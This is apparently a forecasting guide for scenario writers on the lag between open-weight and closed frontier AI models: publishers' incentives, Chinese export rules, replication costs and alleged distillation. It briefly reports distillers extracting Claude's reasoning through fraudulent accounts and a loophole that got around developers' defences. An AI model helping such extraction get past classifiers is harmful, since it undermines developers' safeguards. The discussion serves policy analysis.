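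Companies sometimes hold models back for safety or commercial reasons, as in the Take-Off scenario, and this hides part of the lag. The choice of start date can matter as much as the lag itself. Epoch AI lists o3's publication date as 20 December 2024 and the release date of the version it tested as 16 April 2025. Measuring from December would add almost four months to the lag.

The measured lag also depends on when in the open-model release cycle it is measured. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that a new open-weight model revives talk of a closing gap every four to six months. The lag is shortest on the day of such a release and grows by a month every month until the next one. If a new model arrives every five months and each is four months behind on release, the average lag over time is 6.5 months.

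### Why the true lag may be shorter

Testers may not get the best performance out of an open-weight model. AISI didn't optimise its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt Z.ai wrote for the purpose.

The software around a model can matter much more. The American contractor Booz Allen ranked 18 models by their ability to attack a network, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos, which had scored 80, once the testers connected it to a program that supplied hacking tools and kept it on task. This shows that giving one model better tools can greatly change a ranking, and anyone can build such tools for an open-weight model after its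 release. Sonnet 5 is closed, however, so the result doesn't show that open-weight models would gain more than closed ones.

Slow testing can also hide recent progress. When Epoch AI published its October 2025 estimate, it didn't yet have enough results to score several new open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so it thought the current gap probably looked larger than it was.

### Different skills and misleading trends

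The measured lag can change by more than a year depending on the benchmark. On the ECI, Llama 3.1-405B had caught up with the best closed model of mid-2024. On the four benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, the same release was the first open one to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, part of a model line OpenAI introduced in late 2022. Lags also differ between skills at any one time. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

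Extending a trend from one benchmark is particularly risky. In Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a straight line through past results put the lag at zero on that date. The author doubted the result and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks. In mid-October, seven weeks before the predicted date, Epoch AI still measured a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capability.

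The lag is longer for people running a model at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

### Values for a scenario set in late 2026

Each value below is the time between the public release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. The ranges are judgements, and they extend beyond the measured values where the evidence is old or comes from only one test.

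| Capability | Working value | Defensible range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 6 months | 4 to 8 months | Epoch AI's lenient and strict tests; CAISI on GLM-5.2 |
| Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 to 7 months | AISI; NIST and Epoch AI on GLM-5.3 |
| Long cyberattacks without human help | 7 months | 6 to 12 months | AISI; UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | 7 months | 5 to 10 months | One Epoch AI benchmark |
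| Frontier performance on a consumer graphics card | 12 months | 6 to 18 months | Epoch AI, August 2025 |

For general capability, six months is a better working value than Epoch AI's headline figure of four, because a planner usually wants to know when an open-weight model will be as good rather than when it might be. The range for long cyberattacks extends to a year because the closed models of April 2026 were already six months old by October, and the published tests don't show an open-weight model matching them. Software engineering has no row of its own. CAISI's private benchmark suggests that GLM-5.2 was more than four months behind, but it gives no upper limit.

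A scenario writer should add to the lag any time the developer keeps its model private before release. Suppose a company finishes a model in October 2026 that can carry out long cyberattacks without human help, and releases it as a closed service in December. With the working value of seven months, an open-weight equivalent would appear in July 2027, with a range of June to December. Defenders who get access to the closed model in October would have nine months to prepare, while those who first learn of it in December would have seven.

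## Judging whether developers will keep publishing weights

The July 2027 date in that example holds only if some developer is still willing to publish its weights. A company that has paid to train a model can keep the weights private. Anyone writing a scenario in which strong open-weight models keep appearing therefore has to explain who publishes them and what the publisher gets in return.

### What a developer gains by publishing

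Publishing weights helps a company behind the leaders win users. Few customers will pay for a closed service that is slightly worse than OpenAI's, but many will try a free download. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, a Gartner analyst told TechTarget that open licensing and low prices would help it attract developers worldwide (*China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*). Alibaba did this on a larger scale with its Qwen models. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that by January 2026 users had downloaded them more than a billion times from Hugging Face and built 113,000 variations. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that developers who ran Qwen on their own machines still needed the cloud for heavier work.

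A company can also publish weights to hurt a competitor. In July 2026, Moonshot had promised to publish Kimi K3's weights but was selling access first. Alibaba then announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8 and offered a preview at a tenth of the usual price. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* interpreted this partly as an attempt to disrupt Moonshot's momentum.

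Outsiders may improve what a developer publishes. Lambert notes that when Meta's Llama was the best open model, researchers in both the United States and China experimented on it, and their findings influenced later models. Qwen now has that role. Chinese developers also build on each other's designs. Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* found that Qwen 3.8 and Kimi K3 have very similar architectures. For every layer of full attention (the part of a model that relates pieces of text to each other), both use about three layers of a version that needs less computation.

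*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives further reasons for Chinese start-ups to publish. The attention DeepSeek received in 2025 showed them that an open release can attract investors and staff. They also have too few chips to serve many users while training their next model, and users who download the weights supply their own hardware. The Chinese government also benefits, because businesses abroad come to depend on Chinese technology and American companies face cheaper competition.

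### What a developer gains by stopping

The most obvious reason to stop publishing weights is lost revenue, because anyone who hosts a published model can sell access to it for less than its developer charges. Moonshot's licences show one response. Moonshot asked only that very large commercial users of Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, display the model's name, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. The licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a year later, requires any company that sells access to the model and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Most users can still download and modify the model for free, but Moonshot can now demand payment from its largest resellers.

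Security is another reason, because a developer cannot control downloaded copies. In October 2026, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, Bloomberg). Legal liability could add to the pressure. If courts made developers pay for harm done with published models, a developer could not limit its losses by withdrawing the model.

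Finally, a government can forbid publication or make clear that it disapproves. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights.

These motives affect companies differently. A start-up that rents its computing power gains a lot when users run its models on their own hardware, while a company with large data centres and paying customers gives up more revenue by publishing weights. We should therefore expect the largest companies to be the first to stop publishing the weights of their best models, and their record since 2024 partly supports this.

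### How the main publishers have changed course

Meta was the leading publisher of open weights for several years. Lambert recalls that the open models people discussed were almost always Llamas, but by February 2026 all the leading ones came from China. In April 2026, Meta replaced Llama 4 with a closed model, Muse Spark, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*. Four months later, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, according to the Hindustan Times. Meta has gone from publishing its best models to publishing some and keeping others closed.

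OpenAI has moved slightly toward publishing weights. It published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and then kept its main language models closed. In July 2025, it postponed a planned open-weight model indefinitely because its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted more safety tests. It released the model, gpt-oss, the following month. Its flagship models have remained closed, so gpt-oss is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would ever publish its best models.

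From 2024, Alibaba kept its largest models, the Max series, closed while publishing smaller ones, according to Wallstreetcn. (Jordamøn dates the first closed flagship to September 2025, which overlooks the earlier Max models.) The first exception was Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba released on 13 August 2026. In November 2026, Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without weights and promised to make smaller versions available soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. The launch was therefore a return to Alibaba's usual practice after three months rather than a sign that it was abandoning openness.

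Alibaba's cloud business helps explain that practice. The company wants $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years, and it can't charge for Qwen models that customers run on their own servers. The August release shows that competition can temporarily outweigh this motive, since it came about two weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3.

Other companies have continued to publish weights. Z.ai released those of GLM-5.3 in August, after reviewing its security and warning organisations about flaws in their systems. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the files are on Hugging Face. Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 the same day and promised the weights within days; it had published a preview version in August. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 around the same time,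 according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

### China's draft export rules

Most of these publishers are Chinese, so a scenario writer needs to know what the Chinese government wants. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagreed with observers who concluded that China had committed itself to open weights, because Xi's next point was about ensuring security and control. He also traced the phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 plan that predates modern language models. He thought the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control, and that a cyber threat to Chinese interests was more likely to prompt a crackdown than fear of dissidents using open models.

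On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban some exports and require licences for others. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the details:

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Export AI technology that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Banned above specified thresholds |
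| Export AI technology that helps find software flaws | Licence required above specified thresholds |
| Export the weights of a leading large model | Licence required, but possibly automatic for open-source releases |
| Run such a model in a data centre abroad | Licence required, but possibly automatic if the company built and operates the centre |
| Sell access to such a model through an API or app | Not controlled |
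| Share technology that is already public | Exempt |

The ban therefore covers offensive cyber tools, not open-weight models in general. A model counts as "leading" if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. But Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter threshold, and Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The top-ten test could apply to almost any successful model because the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts.

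The effect on open releases depends on the automatic licences. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson said these licences would let a company export once it had registered the export. If the ministry keeps to this, publishing a large model will require little more than paperwork. But the system would also give officials a list of forthcoming releases and a legal way to stop one.

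Public consultation ended on 15 November, and Akin still described the controls as a proposal five days later. Only the registration requirement is in force. It took effect on 16 October and applies until the final rules replace it.

Early evidence suggests that Beijing isn't using registration to block releases. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the process for publishing models and licensing them abroad, according to a state-media account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax confirmed registering some recent and forthcoming models. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro on schedule is stronger evidence, because the model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the size threshold.

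However, China may remain less open than the autumn releases suggest. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Releases made to beat that deadline wouldn't show what companies will do after it.

### Publishing models that are worse at hacking

Moonshot and Tencent have tried to keep publishing weights while making their models less useful to attackers. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data. Tencent filtered out content on subjects such as writing exploits and breaking into networks, according to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026).

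Moonshot's own test, which nobody outside the company has verified, suggests that the effect was modest. K3.1 Pro solved 81.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It failed twice as often, but it still did better than the previous Kimi model. The best openly available hacking tool may therefore keep improving, though more slowly, even if every developer adopts this method.

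Moonshot's stated policy is also permissive. The company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Read literally, this rules out only a model that is better at hacking than any other in existence. Moonshot could still publish models that match what closed American models could do six months earlier, which is how open-weight developers normally progress.

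Ding and Anderson connect these changes to the draft export ban, but Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro just a week after the ministries published the draft. It could hardly have filtered its data and trained such a large model in that time, so it must have decided to filter before the draft appeared. The government may still have influenced that decision, because according to the state-media account, officials had been consulting the industry since the first half of the year. Moonshot may also have been worried about attacks, or about its reputation ahead of a planned stock-market listing. The motive matters for a forecast because a company that filtered only to satisfy the government might stop if the final rules are lenient.

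### How these decisions change a scenario

The open-weight lag can grow even if copying frontier models remains cheap. Suppose open models are six months behind and every leading developer stops publishing today. A year from now, the best public model will be 18 months behind. Transformation Economy, one of the British scenarios, has the same lag, but only two companies in that scenario can afford to compete. If publication stops while copying stays cheap, perhaps ten companies could still build a model only six months behind the frontier. Any one of them could cut the lag from 18 months to six by publishing its weights.

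A scenario with a long lag should state whether the lag comes from training costs or from developers' decisions to withhold weights. If training is too expensive for most developers, the lag gives defenders some protection until costs fall. But if developers are merely withholding weights, defenders could suddenly lose a year of preparation time.

The small number of publishers also makes sudden changes more likely than separate forecasts for each company would suggest. Chinese developers, for example, share a government that could order them all to stop. To use invented numbers, if five of them each had a 20 per cent chance of ending open releases next year and decided independently, the chance of all five stopping would be about 1 in 3,000. Adding a 5 per cent chance of an order from Beijing would raise that to about 5 per cent. After such an order, the lag would depend on how far Mistral,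 Meta and other publishers outside China were behind the frontier, so a scenario should also estimate their position.

Releases can also slow without any developer deciding to stop publishing weights. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. It expects the interval to reach a year or more if it loses the foreign computing power it rents, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Published models fall further behind the frontier between releases. If Moonshot were the only leading publisher and each new model were still equally far behind on release, doubling the interval would add three months to the average lag. Other publishers would reduce this effect by releasing models in between.

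### Signs of each course

A scenario writer can check which course developers are taking by looking at their releases and at the final Chinese rules.

| Course | Effect on the open-weight lag | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Developers keep publishing their best models | Stays near its present range | The final rules keep automatic licences; Moonshot publishes Kimi K4 soon after it starts selling access |
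| Developers publish small models and sell the best | Grows for the most advanced capabilities | Alibaba publishes only smaller Qwen4 models; DeepSeek or Moonshot does the same; weights arrive later or not at all |
| Developers publish models with weaker dangerous skills | Grows for cyber capability but not for general capability | Independent tests show cyber scores falling behind general scores; more developers filter their training data |
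| Chinese releases stop together | Grows by up to a month every month | Officials refuse or delay several registrations; the final rules omit automatic licences; a Chinese open model plays a part in a serious attack on China |

As of early December 2026, there is evidence for each of the first three courses. Moonshot still publishes its best model, Alibaba doesn't, and both Moonshot and Tencent have weakened their models' hacking abilities. A scenario for 2027 should therefore make a separate assumption about each major publisher instead of calling the whole field open or closed.

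The delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights is an especially useful sign because it can change before a company announces a new policy. The delay was 12 days for K3.1 Pro and about four weeks for Qwen3.8-Max, counting from the preview. If Moonshot were still selling access to K4 three months after launch without publishing the weights, that would suggest its policy had changed.

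A late model is weaker evidence that a developer has stopped publishing weights. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but it may not appear until 2027. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) and The Business Times attribute the delay to American restrictions, not to a decision to withhold the weights. Until Z.ai finishes the model and starts selling access to it, we can't tell from the missing weights whether the company still wants to publish them.

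## Estimating what it costs to replicate a frontier model

A company can publish a model near the frontier only if it can afford to build one. Replicating a frontier model usually costs much less than the first developer paid. Researchers disagree about how fast this cost falls and how much of the saving comes from copying.

### Why the second developer pays less

The second developer buys computing power later, when chips perform more calculations per dollar. It also has better algorithms, which need fewer calculations to reach the same result. Some of these algorithms come from published papers, and staff who change employers bring others. The second developer also knows that the capability is achievable, so it wastes less money on approaches that fail. Finally, it can train on the first model's outputs.

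Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of the savings from chips and algorithms. A developer invests i dollars in training. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts the dollars into calculations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the calculations into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions improve over time, a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more people and companies can reach it (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys a better model, which benefits the leaders too (the performance effect).

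The paper illustrates this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom increases their spending. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to train a model with a new capability. The company follows, and eventually the individual does too, but by then the large investor's models are far better. Capabilities can therefore spread widely while the large investor stays ahead.

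The leading developers' advantage shrinks when performance on a task nears its maximum. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can't do much better than a poor one. But leaders can widen their lead by raising their budgets or keeping their methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023.

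### Calculating the fall in cost

If efficiency improves by the same factor every year, the cost of matching a fixed capability t years after its first appearance is

cost(t) = initial cost / (yearly efficiency factor)^t

For a model that cost $1 billion to train, yearly factors of 3 and 6 give these results:

| Years after the first model | Cost at a factor of 3 | Cost at a factor of 6 |
|---|---|---|
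| 1 | $333 million | $167 million |
| 2 | $111 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $4.6 million |
| 4 | $12 million | $0.8 million |

The cost reaches $10 million after 4.2 years if it falls by a factor of 3 each year, and after 2.6 years if it falls by a factor of 6. After four years, the slower rate gives a cost 16 times as high as the faster rate.

Published estimates don't settle which factor is right. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites yearly improvements of about 1.3 times for hardware and 3 times for algorithms, or 3.9 combined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 for algorithms alone, and multiplying by 1.3 for hardware makes it 2.6 to 7.8.

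Direct comparisons between models are even less conclusive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less training computation. Among these, the computation required fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because it found so few examples.

The factor also isn't constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that algorithms became about 3,360 times more efficient over a decade, while earlier work estimated 22,000 times. These are yearly gains of 2.3 and 2.7 times, so a small disagreement about the yearly rate becomes a large one over ten years. The switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 72 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The gains also depended on how much computation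 a model used, so a factor measured on large training runs may be wrong for a small developer.

Over short periods, the choice of factor matters much less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If hardware improves 1.3 times a year, spending on these training runs must grow about 3.8 times. A rival that stays L years behind therefore needs this share of the leader's current spending:

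share = 1 / (3.8 × yearly efficiency factor)^L

At six months behind, the share is 30 per cent with a factor of 3 and 21 per cent with a factor of 6. At 18 months behind, it falls to 2.6 and 0.9 per cent respectively. A company that wants to stay six months behind therefore needs a budget of the same order as the leader's and must keep raising it, while one that accepts an 18-month lag needs only a few per cent of the leader's budget.

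### What DeepSeek's figures covered

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the best-known test of these ideas. DeepSeek built it from V3, a general model it had published a month earlier. The company reported that V3's final training run cost $5.576 million, based on about 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. In September 2025, it reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000. Most of that paid for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at solving problems.

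*DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, noted that the V3 figure challenged assumptions about the resources a frontier developer needs. Investors reacted to R1's release, and the chipmaker Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. But many people compared the cost of one training run with the entire budgets of American companies.

| Sum | What it covers | What it leaves out |
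|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | The training that turned V3 into R1 | V3 itself, earlier research, staff |
| $5.576 million | V3's final training run, at rental prices | Research, experiments, failed runs, data, staff, the purchase of chips |
| About $1 billion | The 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips that DeepSeek reportedly held | Staff and running costs |

Bank of America called the $5.576 million figure "misleading" because it excluded research and experiments, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek's paper had already stated these exclusions. The $1 billion estimate comes from Amodei, who acknowledged that the report of 50,000 chips might be wrong. If it was right, DeepSeek had perhaps a third to a half as many chips as the leading American companies, and its total spending was not vastly different from theirs.

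Each sum estimates the replication cost for a different kind of developer. A new company would have to buy or rent chips, hire researchers and pay for failed experiments, so its bill would be much closer to $1 billion than to $6 million. A laboratory that already had the staff and chips could use the cost of the final run as its estimate. Once DeepSeek had published V3's weights and described its method, a skilled team could try to build a reasoning model for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Open release therefore spreads the original model and also reduces the cost of the next replication.

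### Whether DeepSeek beat the trend

Amodei argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. He runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and wrote the essay to defend American controls on chip exports to China, so his arithmetic needs checking. He put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". If we assume $30 million, Sonnet cost 5.4 times as much as V3's final run. DeepSeek trained V3 about eight months after Anthropic trained Sonnet, and in that time a cost that falls by a factor of 3 or 6 a year would fall by a factor of only 2.1 or 3.3.

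Amodei explained the rest by arguing that V3 was a weaker model, equivalent to one trained with about half the effective computing power. This doubles the expected cost reduction to a factor of between 4.2 and 6.6, which fits the reported cost. But if V3 was as good as Sonnet, DeepSeek cut costs by much more than the trend predicts. The conclusion that V3 was on trend therefore depends on a competitor's judgement of its quality, although Amodei also noted that Sonnet remained well ahead on tasks such as real-world coding.

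He was less accurate about what would follow. He thought several companies could produce good reasoning models only because reinforcement learning was new and still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. Nearly two years later, several Chinese developers still release models that are only months behind the frontier.

### What changed in scenarios after R1

Scenarios written since R1 tend to assume a smaller gap between the United States and China, as Take-Off and Slow Burn do in the British set of 2026. Cheap replication also appears as a separate way for rivals to catch up. In the Centre for Future Generations' Decentralised mayhem, for example, a rival catches up by hiring researchers rather than stealing weights.

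Scenario writers also rely less on computing power as a barrier to competitors. The British team's removal of constraints from its distribution axis fits this trend, but the team gave a different reason, so we can't attribute the change to R1. Other Chinese models had also narrowed the gap by then.

Writers had no reason to conclude that frontier AI had become cheap or that the leaders had lost their advantage. R1 roughly matched a type of model that OpenAI had already released, and being able to replicate a model cheaply doesn't imply that developing the first one is cheap. Richer companies could also use DeepSeek's efficiency gains to train better models for the same money, which is another example of the performance effect.

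R1 also did not show that export controls on chips had failed. Amodei pointed out that the controls were never meant to stop a company from acquiring tens of thousands of chips, and that keeping millions out of China was a more realistic aim. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet many people in Washington still see China as about to catch up. A scenario that puts the two countries level because of R1 adjusts too far in China's favor.

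### What American companies say rivals copied

These estimates exclude distillation, which can save a developer some of the most expensive work. American companies now spend more than half their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5 per cent in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Reinforcement learning is slow because the model has to find solutions for itself. A rival can instead train its model to imitate those solutions. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

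Unlike that experiment, which involved one company's own models, the dispute is over Chinese companies that allegedly used American models without permission. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News, OpenAI alleged in the memo that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid the accounts' origin, and that employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically.

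Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic made a much larger accusation against Alibaba, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

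| Company accused | Date of Anthropic's accusation | Exchanges alleged | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | More than 151 million | Improving the Qwen models |

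Anthropic says it identified the first three companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude model's release. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, because the account records belong to Anthropic and its partners.

Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also has a political interest because, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes, it has consistently supported export restrictions. The company argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models and therefore doesn't show that the restrictions have failed. This argument could be correct, but Anthropic would benefit if policymakers believed it.

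Chinese documents support part of this account. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters found that Chinese researchers used American models to produce answers and code, and that companies built software to automate the process. This shows that distillation is common in China, but the records mostly concern smaller, specialised models. They don't confirm Anthropic's figures or show how much Kimi or Qwen gained. In talks with American officials, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique.

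American and Chinese companies also build on each other's work. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. The Chinese developers had published the weights of those models, whereas Anthropic's terms prohibit the copying it alleges.

### Anthropic's countermeasures

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic claimed in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, because this is the most useful material for training another model.

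The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three measures. Anthropic restricts how reasoning data can move between accounts. It uses a two-stage classifier to block requests that try to extract reasoning, and by its own count this flags less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. It also bans persistent offenders, caps their use and charges them even for requests it blocks.

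These measures cost Anthropic money, perhaps about 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue according to Hindustan Times, which makes it harder to dismiss the campaign as mere publicity. But the claimed reduction is the company's own early estimate. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that it refers to the amount of reasoning text extracted. Distillers can still learn from final answers or turn to other companies' models, and Anthropic has warned that the effect may not last.

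Developers have to keep revising their defences against distillation because distillers keep finding new ways around them. In July 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) stated that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning. By October, Anthropic and OpenAI were closing a loophole, discovered in August, that had given Chinese companies access to that reasoning.

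### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

Lambert, an American researcher who helps build open models, doubted in February that distillation was a crucial factor. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange, which would be enough to help noticeably. A comparable dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens.

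But Lambert argued that data alone doesn't make a strong model. Training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, so developers have to learn which data to use and how. Reinforcement learning also requires a model to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts. Lambert has a stake in the debate too, since open-model developers like him rely on outputs from other companies' models.

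Alleged copying has grown greatly since he wrote. At his assumed length per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, about ten times his estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax combined. His point about reinforcement learning still applies, but the argument that the quantities are small is now much weaker.

Sokhansanj made the related objection that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet was among China's strongest developers. If copying explained most of the progress, we might expect the heaviest copiers to have the best models. However, Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected, and OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of copying its models too. Three companies are also too few to establish a pattern.

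The only numerical estimate of distillation's effect comes from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington. Hindustan Times puts Chinese AI about three to six months behind the best American models and reports Khan's view that the gap could almost double without distillation. Distillation would then save Chinese developers up to three to six months. This is one expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but scenario writers can test it.

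A developer with a fixed budget can match a capability once the cost has fallen to that budget. At a fourfold fall per year, the cost drops by 29 per cent in three months and by half in six. If Khan is right, distillation therefore helps a Chinese developer about as much as cutting its training costs by 30 to 50 per cent. That saving is large, but much smaller than phrases such as "a fraction of the cost" suggest.

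Distillation also makes the follower depend on the leader. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. One reported reason was fear of the White House. He also reportedly said that copying could help ByteDance narrow the gap with Claude but not overtake it.

This dependence matters in any scenario where American companies slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips and distillation. If American developers paused, a rival that relied on copying would soon run out of new material, while one with strong research of its own would keep advancing. Today's lag could be six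 months in either case, so a planner can't infer from it how long a pause could safely last.

### Values for a scenario

The table below applies these estimates to a model that cost $1 billion to train. The middle column assumes the cost falls by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, and the right-hand column reduces the results by a further 30 to 50 per cent to reflect Khan's estimate.

| Time after the first model | Cost without distillation | Cost with distillation |
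|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $410 million to $580 million | $200 million to $410 million |
| 1 year | $170 million to $330 million | $80 million to $240 million |
| 2 years | $28 million to $110 million | $14 million to $79 million |

These sums cover the final training run of a developer that already has staff, chips and working methods. A newcomer would also need to acquire these, which could cost more than the run itself. If distillation contributes almost nothing, which is consistent with Lambert's argument, the middle column applies to everyone.

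Models trained after October 2026 will provide a partial test of Khan's estimate. If the new defences hold, other American companies adopt similar ones and distillation matters as much as he thinks, the lag should start to grow during 2027. But on 16 November Washington announced tighter restrictions on China's access to chips, which could also lengthen the lag. A longer lag would therefore be weak evidence for his view, while an unchanged one would count against it unless distillers had found a way around the defences.

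## Writing weight theft into a scenario

Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can query. When a developer keeps its best model for internal use, a rival has to build an equivalent or steal the weights. Well-known AI narratives often depend on a secret model that speeds up AI research, so theft is the obvious way for a rival to get it. Theft also suits a story because it transfers the capability to the rival in a day and gives two governments a reason to confront each other.

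### How China steals Agent-2

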